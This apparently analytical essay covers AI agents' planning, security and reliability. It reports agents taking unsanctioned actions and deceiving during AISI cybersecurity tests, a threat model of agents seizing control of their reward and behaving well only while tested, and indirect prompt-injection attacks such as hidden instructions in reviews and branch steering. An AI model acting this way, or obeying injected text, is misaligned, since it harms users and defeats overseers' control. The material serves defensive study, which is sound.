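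Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, but this isn't a good estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. A single agent took most of these actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts left by an earlier one, so the runs weren't independent. AISI also can't tell to what extent the agent believed the scenario was fictional.

AISI attributes the behaviour to agents pursuing their task persistently and describes the deception as a by-product. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls it "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants wishes literally.

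In both incidents, agents found long series of steps that nobody had given them and changed course when a step failed, so planning risks are hard to dismiss as purely theoretical. But neither investigation tested whether better planning made the harm more likely. That would require giving stronger and weaker planners the same impossible task, access and instructions. The agents' task also involved breaking into computers, so their behavior is weak evidence of what they would do on an ordinary task such as booking a hotel. And the goal of passing a test can explain everything they did, without assuming that they sought power for its own sake or had plans beyond the task.

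### Long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell base a proposal for new laws on a definition that also centres on planning. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

They argue that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would be dangerous if people controlled its reward. Suppose a company rewards an agent for good work and can withhold the reward. The agent could do good work, or it could take control of whatever delivers the reward and prevent anyone from interfering. If it plans well enough to have a realistic chance of taking control, that option is worth more to it because it would secure the reward permanently.

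They also argue that testing can't show that such an agent is safe. A test is dangerous if it gives the agent a real chance to escape human control, and otherwise uninformative, because the agent might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. They conclude that governments should prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Since tests can't identify these agents safely, regulators would look at the resources used to build them, such as computing power, and developers would have to report what they build.

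This definition is much narrower than the one by Mitchell and colleagues. The Lisbon agent creates context-specific plans, but its horizon is a few days and it couldn't take over anything, so it would remain legal. The narrower definition also fits the argument better, because the argument depends on each part of it. The agent needs a goal to have a reason to interfere, a long horizon for interference to be useful, and enough ability to succeed.

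The July incidents support the concern about testing, since the harm happened during tests and AISI couldn't tell what its agents took to be real. But they also show a weakness in the definition, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked towards a goal only days away, and a law about long horizons might not have covered them. Shortening the horizon to a few days would cover ordinary coding agents too. The word "designed" is also a problem, because a developer might train a model on short tasks and find that it can plan for much longer. Regulators could avoid this by judging a system by what it can do, but they would then need the tests that Cohen and colleagues don't trust.

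### Building systems that aren't agents

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests responding differently, by building powerful AI that isn't an agent. The two main parts of this proposed system, called Scientist AI, would be a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference system that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty, so if several theories fit the data, the answer would reflect all of them.

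Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act. Their proposed Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals of its own and very limited means to act. If this works, the system would have no reason to pursue instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or staying switched on, because it wouldn't be trying to achieve anything. They hope scientists could use it for research. It could also act as a guardrail for other agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

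One objection is that people want agents. A company that needs someone to book flights or fix bugs won't be satisfied with a system that only answers questions, and a competitor will sell it an agent that does the work. Companies could partly address this by keeping their agents and adding Scientist AI as a guardrail.

But the guardrail has to evaluate more than single actions. If it allows any action with less than a 0.1% chance of causing harm, an agent that takes 1,000 independent steps just under this limit has about a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. The guardrail would also approve both of the steps that lost the user's photos, unless it considered what the agent had already done.

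Another objection is that a good enough question-answering system is easy to turn into an agent. A developer could ask it which action is most likely to get the user to Lisbon on time, have ordinary software carry out that action, report the result and ask again. The whole system would then pursue a goal even though the model has none of its own. Keeping Scientist AI non-agentic therefore depends on who can build such software around it, as well as on how its makers train it.

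Scientist AI might even count as an agent under the planning definition, for the same reason as the chatbot that writes an itinerary. Bengio and colleagues could reply that predicting which plan would work is different from trying to make it work. This distinction is reasonable, but the planning definition doesn't include it.

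## Why does planning from context create security risks?

Attackers can also exploit planning from context, although none were involved in the accidents described so far. An agent changes its plan in response to what it reads, so anyone who can write something it will read has some influence over the plan. The Lisbon agent reads airline sites, hotel reviews and the user's email, and strangers write most of these.

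An attacker who forced the availability check to return "yes" could only change the choice between a flight and a train. But a hotel review can contain any sentence, including one that describes a new task.

### How indirect prompt injection works

Researchers call prompt injection indirect when the hidden instructions are in material the agent reads during its task rather than in the user's message. On the Lisbon trip, the user's request is an instruction and a hotel review is data, but the model generates its next tool call from a single text that contains both. As Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo*, language models have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. Adding a label such as "this comes from a website" doesn't give them one, because the label is also text.

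Suppose an attacker writes a review asking for the user's passport details. If the model responds by calling the email tool with those details, the scaffold receives a valid call and runs it with the user's permissions. The attack succeeds without the attacker having access to the mailbox, because the agent already has that access.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) distinguishes attacks that make the agent use a tool the user never asked for from attacks that make it use the right tool with the attacker's details. In the second kind, an agent might pay for a hotel as planned but send the money to a different account. This is probably harder to notice, because the user expects a payment.

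These attacks can also work on deployed products. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a now-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

An agent that ignored every instruction in outside material would be safe from malicious ones, but it couldn't do much of its work. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a checkout page with an instruction to log in first, which an agent must follow to buy anything. They add that an instruction in a site's official menus generally deserves more trust than the same instruction in a user's review.

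### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its legitimate authority because someone else led it to. The standard example is a compiler on a shared computer that has permission to write to the billing file so it can charge customers for its use. A customer without this permission tells the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites everyone's bills.

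An agent with access to a mailbox is in the same position. The mail server confirms that the agent may send email for this user, but this check can't reveal that the idea of sending the email came from a hotel review.

The owner can fix the problem by making the compiler use the customer's permissions whenever it acts on the customer's request. This is harder with a language-model agent because the user's request and the review both influence its tool call, and an ordinary scaffold doesn't record what each contributed. In *AI Agents Under Threat*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2024) blamed part of the problem on agent designs that assumed outside sources were trustworthy.

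### How often attacks succeed

AgentDojo's results are now out of date, but researchers still use its 97 tasks, which involve office work, the messaging app Slack, travel and banking. Debenedetti and colleagues paired these tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending money to a stranger, to make 629 test cases. They used ordinary code to check whether the attacker had succeeded.

Most of the detailed tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o. An attack that addressed the model and the user by name succeeded in 47.7% of cases. A version without names succeeded in 45.8%, and one that got the user's name wrong succeeded in only 23.2%. Attacks in the Slack tasks succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because the attacker controlled much of what the agent read. None of the attacks got the agent both to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email the user's personal information to the attacker.

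*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Staff from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK's AISI and several companies whose models took part helped write the paper. Competitors wrote text for one place in a scenario, such as an email or a code comment. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and usually also leave no sign of it in its final answer.

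About 3% of the attempts succeeded. The rate was 4.8% for agents that called tools, 3.1% for those that operated a computer through its screen and 2.5% for coding agents. It also varied by model, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task. The later competition showed no clear relationship between capability and vulnerability.

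The competition's rates aren't comparable with AgentDojo's, because they include much trial and error by people of varying skill. Participants could also see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, advantages that most real attackers lack. But even a 0.5% success rate is a problem when attempts are easy to repeat, because 1,000 attempts would produce about five successes. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a set of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

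Many tests use the same attack text every time, so a defence can score well by recognising the wording. In AutoDojo, a separate language model rewrites the attack over six rounds, using only the success rate of each version as feedback. PIGuard, a filter for injected instructions, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini but only 72% of the rewritten ones.

### Attacks on vague requests

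Ma and colleagues also grouped AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left for outside material to determine. The table shows how often the fixed attack succeeded against agents with no added defence.

| What the user specifies | Example | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action and all its details | Change my address to the one given here | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| The action, but not all its details | Pay the bill in this file | 63.9% | 54.6% |
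| Neither | Do everything on my online to-do list | 87.5% | 83.3% |

This is the best evidence here that adaptability itself creates risk, because the same attack works about twice as often when the user lets outside material determine the action. But the tasks may differ in other ways, such as how much text the attacker controls, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptability. Both models are also small and no longer new. The fixed attack almost never worked on another small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, even without a defence.

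### Fixing the plan before reading

The most direct defence is to make the plan before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written. AgentDojo included a simple version called a tool filter, in which the model uses the user's request to pick the tools it will need and loses access to the rest. The filter reduced the success rate of attacks to 7.5%, largely because many tasks only required reading, while the attacks required sending something. It can't help when the task and the attack need the same tools, which was true of 17% of the test cases.

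A developer can also make the agent commit to its actions in advance. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this "plan-then-execute". In its example, an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. A malicious calendar entry can change the email's text, but it can't add a second email or change the recipient.

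Like classical planning, this fixes the sequence of actions in advance, so the agent can't adapt to what it finds along the way. An agent booking a trip to Lisbon couldn't look for a cheaper hotel after the fare went up if it had already committed to one flight and one hotel.

Plan-then-execute is one of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. The other five are:

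- action selector: the model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never reads the results
- map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether it is an invoice, so a malicious document can lie only about itself
- dual LLM: one model plans and uses tools, while another with no tools reads the untrusted text; the planning model can pass the other's answers on to a tool without reading them
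- code-then-execute: the model writes a complete program for the task before any untrusted data arrives
- context minimisation: the software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply, so that, for example, a customer can't talk a car dealer's chatbot into a discount

A developer who uses these patterns has to decide what the agent is for and accept that it can't do other things. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this limit is unavoidable for now, because they doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees.

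### Separating control from data

CaMeL, which some of AgentDojo's creators published in 2025, is the best-known attempt to keep more of that generality. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A planning model, given only trusted information such as the user's request and tool descriptions, writes a short Python program. A second model, with no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the developer's security policies before every tool call.

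For the Lisbon trip, the program might find a flight, have the second model extract the fare, and then book a hotel in the centre if at least 390 euros were left, or a cheaper one if not. The interpreter would record that the fare came from the airline's site. A policy could let information from the site determine the amount of a payment but not who receives it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) uses "endorsement" to mean permission for less trusted data to influence a protected decision.

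CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the program. The text can still affect which existing branch runs and what goes into each tool call. The policies are meant to limit any resulting damage, so this part of the protection depends on how good the policies are.

In planning terms, the program is a plan with branches, and such plans grow quickly. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo's tasks, because the planning model had to prepare for pop-ups and failed clicks it couldn't see. These agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction.

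Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces agents' performance in simpler settings. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but it caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models they tested.

The choice of tasks makes an even bigger difference. According to Li and colleagues, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, each with at least one helpful instruction in outside material. For example, an agent may find out during a purchase that it needs a code from the user's email. The table gives their results with GPT-4o.

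| Defence | What it restricts | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool filter | The list of tools, for the whole task | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Access to tools, with updates during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | The plan, though a checking model can allow changes | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | The whole program | 0% | 0% |

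CaMeL has 0% in the last column only because the agent couldn't do anything, harmful or useful. It also completed no tasks with the three other models in the main comparison. DRIFT has the best balance in the table, but it reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half.

Li and colleagues' test probably exaggerates the drawback for everyday use, because real work includes many tasks that an agent can plan in advance. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which is a sensible response when a plan no longer fits. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

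### Attacks that get past CaMeL

An attacker who can't add a step to an agent's plan may still be able to choose which of the existing steps it takes. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". For example, many websites show a cookie notice, so a sensible plan includes a branch for closing it. An attacker can put a fake notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicks on it and ends up on the attacker's site without departing from its plan. Policies are little help, because no one can tell what a click will do without knowing what is under the cursor.

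CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. All three used CaMeL, without additional security policies. The coordinating agent never exposed its own planning model to the malicious text in the database, but it included a summary of the data in its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated both the instructions and the summary as coming from its user, and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

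The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. At 0.2%, the failure constructed in the paper seems uncommon in these tests, but it shows that securing each agent separately doesn't secure the whole system. Agents also completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

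### A policy for each task

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, which lets the agent keep changing its plan but limits the actions it can take under any plan. Its premise is that whether an action is appropriate depends on the task. Deleting emails is fine when the user wants to clear out junk, but not when she wants a summary of her inbox.

When a request arrives, a language model writes a policy for that task alone. The model has access only to the request and information the developer has marked as trusted, such as the names of files but not their contents. If the user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy might allow it to send messages to company addresses with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbid it to delete anything. Ordinary code then checks each action against the policy, so an injected instruction can't override the check.

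This guarantees that the agent won't take an action outside the policy if the developer chose the trusted information well. The policy itself may still be wrong. For instance, an attacker could try to get the agent to send false information to a colleague, which the example policy allows.

In a small test with Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, the agent completed an average of 12 out of 20 tasks with Conseca, 14 without any policy, and zero with a fixed policy that banned all changes. The agent completed fewer tasks with Conseca than without a policy partly because Conseca blocked steps that weren't strictly necessary but that the agent couldn't manage without.

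The evidence on security is thinner. Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email asking that messages about urgent security problems be forwarded to another address. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her email. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in her urgent emails. The user may have wanted them forwarded in that case, but this kind of request also gives an attacker the most opportunity. Conseca can't predict which actions the request will need, because that depends on the contents of the emails, which the policy model isn't allowed to read.

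### Is the problem planning or language models?

A classical planner that acts on observations also depends on outside information, so an attacker can make it choose the wrong flight by falsifying a fare. But the fare is only a number, so it can't give the planner a new goal or an action that isn't in its model, whereas a sentence in a review can give a language model both.

A language model can follow an injected instruction even when it isn't planning anything. Qi and colleagues note that prompt injection can make a chatbot produce misleading text, while the same attack on an agent with tools can run code or leak data. This suggests that the basic weakness is in the language model, and that tools and longer plans make it more harmful.

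The results for vague and precise requests are consistent with this, but they also suggest that planning contributes. When the user specifies the action and every detail, nothing a stranger writes should affect the plan. The fixed attack still succeeded 43.3% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, which a system that kept instructions and data apart would have avoided. But if the user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the list is supposed to contain instructions. The agent then has to work out which entries the user would want it to follow, and it can't do that just by separating instructions from data.

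A better experiment would give the same tasks, tools and false information to an ordinary language-model agent and to a planner that receives outside facts only in a fixed form, such as a price or a yes-or-no answer. If an attack worked only on the ordinary agent, it would succeed because that agent mixes instructions with data, but if it worked on both, the cause would be planning from information that an attacker controls. Tests of CaMeL come close to this. In them, injected text couldn't add steps to a single agent's plan, but a fake cookie notice could still steer the agent.

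If a model learned to separate instructions from data perfectly, attacks on fully specified tasks should almost disappear, while open-ended tasks should remain harder to protect. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to follow the user's request and not instructions in the data, offers an early test. Li and colleagues report that attacks on it succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% on their own open-ended tasks. Without an attack, it completed 55% of the open-ended tasks. These results fit the prediction, though the open-ended tasks are also longer and more complicated. Li and colleagues suspect that many newer models have trained on the best-known attack texts, so a low success rate for a fixed attack may only show that a model recognises the wording.

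On this evidence, taking over an agent with injected instructions is mainly a problem with language models, and better models or stricter designs could largely solve it. But attackers could still use false information to steer any planner that relies on information from strangers. For example, an agent that always knew whose instructions to follow could still book a bad hotel because the reviews were fake.

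## What makes an agent's plans unreliable?

An agent can fail even when it has the right goal and nobody attacks it. It may get a step wrong or follow a plan that depends on a false assumption. Such failures are more likely in long tasks because each step is another chance to make a mistake.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the agent succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it could get only about one step in 10,000 wrong.

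The steps in a real plan are rarely independent. An agent that takes 100 steps to plan a trip might misread the date on 5% of trips, get 20 steps wrong on each of those, and make no other mistakes. It would get 99% of its steps right on average, and 95% of its trips would succeed.

An early mistake can also make later ones more likely, which matters if the agent could otherwise have recovered. Xu describes this problem in agents that learn by copying experts. A small deviation can take the agent into a situation the experts never faced, where it has nothing to copy. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a paper on generating tasks for training agents, likewise warns that small early deviations can lead to a series of errors the agent can't undo.

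Checking for mistakes makes an agent's plans much more reliable. If a check catches 90% of the mistakes in the first example and the agent fixes all of those, the success rate rises from 37% to about 90%. If the check catches only half, the success rate is 61%. Checks can also be too strict. One that wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps would interrupt almost two-thirds of 100-step tasks.

A second copy of the same model may be a poor checker of the first copy's work, since it could make the same mistakes. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) cite research in which agents built on the same model often failed together. They warn against multiplying the reliabilities of separate agents without evidence that the agents fail independently.

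Replanning can't help with a mistake that the agent never notices or can't undo. Xu therefore recommends checking actions before they take effect, with extra checks or human confirmation for the most consequential ones.

Many agents seem to struggle to notice failed actions and recover from them. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. They sorted the failed attempts by main visible symptom. On average, about 80% of a model's failures involved not recovering from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. Some agents carried on as if the failed action had worked.

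### Two agents that both average 80%

The measure pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, averaged across tasks. It comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. If the attempts are independent, the chance for each task is the agent's success rate on that task raised to the power k, though *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that they often aren't. A different measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

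The table compares two imaginary agents. One has an 80% chance of success on every task, while the other always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest.

| Measure | 80% chance on every task | Always solves the same 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 17% | 80% |
| pass@8 | over 99.9% | 80% |

The average doesn't show whether failures are spread across all the tasks or concentrated in some of them, which affects what a user should do about them. A programmer who can test each result and discard the bad ones should prefer the first agent, whose failures are spread out, because with three attempts and a perfect test it would solve 99% of the tasks. Someone who needs an agent to issue refunds should probably prefer the second, whose failures are concentrated, because a wrong refund is hard to take back. Once the user learns which tasks that agent can't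 do, a person can do them instead.

Real agents usually fall somewhere between these two. Li, Ko and colleagues ran each of their tasks 20 times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded on an average of 66.5% of attempts and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 on 57.4%, a gap of about nine points. But Opus 5 succeeded on all 20 attempts for about 48% of tasks and Kimi-K3 for only 18%, a gap of 30 points. Even Kimi-K3 is far from the first imaginary agent, because if it had a 57% chance on every task, it would almost never succeed on all 20 attempts. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

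*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures capability by average success and reliability by success on every run (pass^k). The distinction is useful, but the two measures overlap, because an agent's pass^k can never be higher than its average.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR also estimates an 80% horizon, which is shorter because agents succeed more often on shorter tasks.

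An agent's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, by an amount that depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours, meaning that it succeeds at half of tasks that long. If its odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, its 80% horizon is one hour. If it instead has the same risk of failure in every minute, its 80% horizon is about 77 minutes. In both cases, a user who needs 99% success could give it only tasks of two to four minutes. These curves are illustrations, not METR's results, but under either assumption, a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that a user can leave the agent alone for four hours.

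*Beyond pass@1* (2026) objects that METR's research doesn't analyse how results vary across repeated runs. A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could come from an agent that always solves the same half of them or from one that might fail any of them on a given run.

METR can also no longer reliably measure the longest 50% horizons with its current tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. The 80% horizon should remain useful for longer because it depends on shorter tasks.

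### Twelve measures of reliability

In engineering, reliability usually means the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) argues that this definition doesn't yet work for AI agents, because people haven't agreed what counts as a failure or which conditions an agent should handle. The planning definition suggests why this is difficult, since nobody can list the conditions for an agent that works in environments nobody specified beforehand.

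Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions, and robustness means coping when conditions change. Predictability means that the agent's confidence indicates when it will fail. Safety means that failures cause limited harm. They divide these dimensions into twelve metrics, each with a maximum score of 1.

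| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Types of action | How similar the mix of actions is across runs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | How similar the sequence is across runs |
| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and other resource use vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy |
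| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change ÷ normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has higher confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − the average squared gap between confidence and result |
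| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − the average severity of violations, counting only tasks that have one |

Outcome consistency distinguishes the two imaginary agents without giving either credit for its average accuracy. Over many runs, the agent with an 80% chance on every task scores 0.36, while the agent that always solves the same tasks scores 1. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the metric is of little use without accuracy.

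The first version of the study, from February 2026, covered 14 models released over 18 months. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 24 months, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They used 26 of τ-bench's airline customer-service tasks and excluded the other 24 because earlier research had found errors in them.

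Rabanser and colleagues had the agents attempt each task five times under identical conditions. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. A language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious the violations were.

Agents often failed to repeat their successes. They tended to choose similar types of action each time but in a different order, which Rabanser and colleagues interpret as a sign of unstable planning. That is reasonable for some tasks, but looking up a hotel before a flight in one run and after it in another isn't necessarily a fault. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied paths can be useful and let users leave out the metrics that measure this variation.

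Rewording the instructions caused more trouble than technical faults, which most agents handled well. The result on faults seems at odds with the failures that Li, Ko and colleagues found, but the fault test may have been fairly easy. It introduced a fault in 20% of calls, but in the pseudocode the testing software then retries the failed call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. If the real test worked this way, the agent had to deal with a fault in only about 2% of calls.

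### Does reliability improve with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy improved greatly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and excludes safety.

However, reliability scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* rise with capability. The least accurate agent solves 17% of tasks and has a reliability score of 0.69, while the most reliable one solves 75% and scores 0.87. The gap from a perfect score shrinks by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13, while the error rate falls from 83% to 25%. Whether the reliability gain is "small" therefore depends on the scale used. It's safer to say that reliability improves more slowly than accuracy, especially on open-ended tasks.

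Some parts of reliability may get worse as models get larger. Larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust, but smaller ones were often equally or more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, so their runs vary more. But part of the difference may come from agents failing consistently. For example, the agent that solves only 17% of tasks has the fifth-highest outcome consistency of the 15 agents.

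The formula for outcome consistency has also changed since the first version. The original gave a score of zero to any task on which an agent both succeeded and failed, even if it succeeded four times out of five. Rabanser and colleagues corrected the mistake after several readers noticed it, and the agents now score between 0.55 and 0.87. With only five runs, the corrected metric is somewhat generous, since an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of zero.

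In *New Paper*, a post about the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss the objection that reliability won't matter once agents are accurate enough. They think this would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for high-stakes work without human supervision, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. They admit that a straight-line projection of reliability reaches 100% in about three years, but they don't trust it because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. That expectation is a judgement their data can't confirm, though the calculation with 100 steps does explain why gains beyond 99% matter.

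### How a plan goes wrong

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still fail because it made a wrong assumption early on. The Lisbon user's calendar might show her nine o'clock meeting as ten o'clock because it uses Berlin time. If the agent assumes the calendar shows Lisbon time, it may book a flight that arrives too late. The flight search, payment and confirmation all work, so the agent won't find the mistake by checking each step against the plan. It would have to check the plan against the original request. If it makes a mistake like this on 10% of trips, improving the later steps can't raise its success rate above 90%.

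Rabanser and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem when they reworded instructions, which lowered several models' accuracy much more on GAIA than on τ-bench. They suggest an agent that misreads a GAIA question can follow the wrong line of research for many steps, whereas τ-bench allows fewer sequences of actions, which limits the effect of a misreading.

A plan can also fail to cover something that happens. For example, an agent that has planned only for a confirmation or a refusal may treat a hotel's reply of "request received" as a confirmation and leave the user without a room. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents correctly go ahead, divert or stop during an analysis, gives some evidence that they are bad at changing course. Of the 13 agents tested, 11 had no task among the 18 requiring diversion where they got every decision right in all three attempts. The best agent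 had two. The set of tasks is small, and the results don't show whether the agents failed to consider diverting or considered it and decided against it.

An agent that misjudges uncertainty can choose the wrong branch or fail to ask for help. Suppose a missed connection would cost the user 100 euros and asking her takes 5 euros' worth of her time. If her answer would prevent the problem, the agent should ask whenever the chance of missing the connection is above 5%. An agent that estimates the chance at 2% when it is really 30% won't ask, which saves the user 5 euros' worth of time but leaves her with an expected loss of 30 euros.

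In the Princeton tests, newer models were noticeably better calibrated, but all agents were still overconfident on τ-bench. For most of them, confidence on that benchmark was about as useful as a random guess for deciding which results to trust. Good calibration alone wouldn't solve this. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which 30% failed. The agents gave their confidence only after finishing, so these results don't show whether they could recognise a risky plan in time to change it.

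### Recovering from a failure

Pan and colleagues keep the four Princeton dimensions and add two for systems that act or retain memory. Recoverability is whether people or software can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. Possible measures include the average time to detect and repair a failure, and how often attempts to undo one succeed. Governability is whether people can audit and constrain the system's decisions over time. For example, an auditor should be able to trace where a stored fact came from and make sure that a required deletion happens.

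Two agents with the same error rate can cause very different losses. One might book the wrong date and notice while cancellation is still free, but the other might not notice until the airport. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that testers report how often an agent recovers and how long it takes to reach a safe state. It keeps the metrics separate and recommends setting a minimum for each before testing, so that a high score on one can't compensate for a dangerous score on another.

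Pan and colleagues count stopping or asking a person as reliable behaviour when an agent recognises that its reasoning is incomplete. A simple success rate would count this as a failure, which might encourage developers to build agents that guess. But an agent that stopped on every task would be useless, so testers should also report how much work an agent completes.

### Does safety belong inside reliability?

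Rabanser and colleagues include safety as a dimension of reliability because the engineering fields they draw on consider how bad failures are as well as how often they happen. They define safety narrowly as how often an agent breaks set rules and how serious the violations are, which leaves out attacks and whether the agent has the right values. They exclude safety from their overall reliability score because averaging it with the other dimensions could hide rare disasters.

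Their safety score has a similar problem. It equals 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that destroys a database in one task out of 1,000 scores 0.999, while an agent that makes a minor error in one task out of 100 scores lower, at 0.9975. On this scale, the worst violation counts as only four times as bad as a minor one, though it could easily be thousands of times worse. The separate harm metric would show the difference, so a developer shouldn't rely on the combined score.

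Testing safety and reliability together makes sense because the same repeated runs can provide evidence about both. But treating safety as part of reliability can be misleading. The travel agent that always holds five refundable seats and releases four could score well on consistency, robustness and predictability. It would also score well on compliance unless someone had thought to write a rule against holding extra seats.

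Older engineering research uses "dependability" as the broad term and treats reliability and safety as separate attributes within it. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton acknowledge this arrangement but kept "reliability", partly because dependability also covers uptime, ease of repair and other matters they didn't study. The older arrangement seems better for analysing the risks of agents, because making an agent more consistent can also make it do the same harm more consistently.

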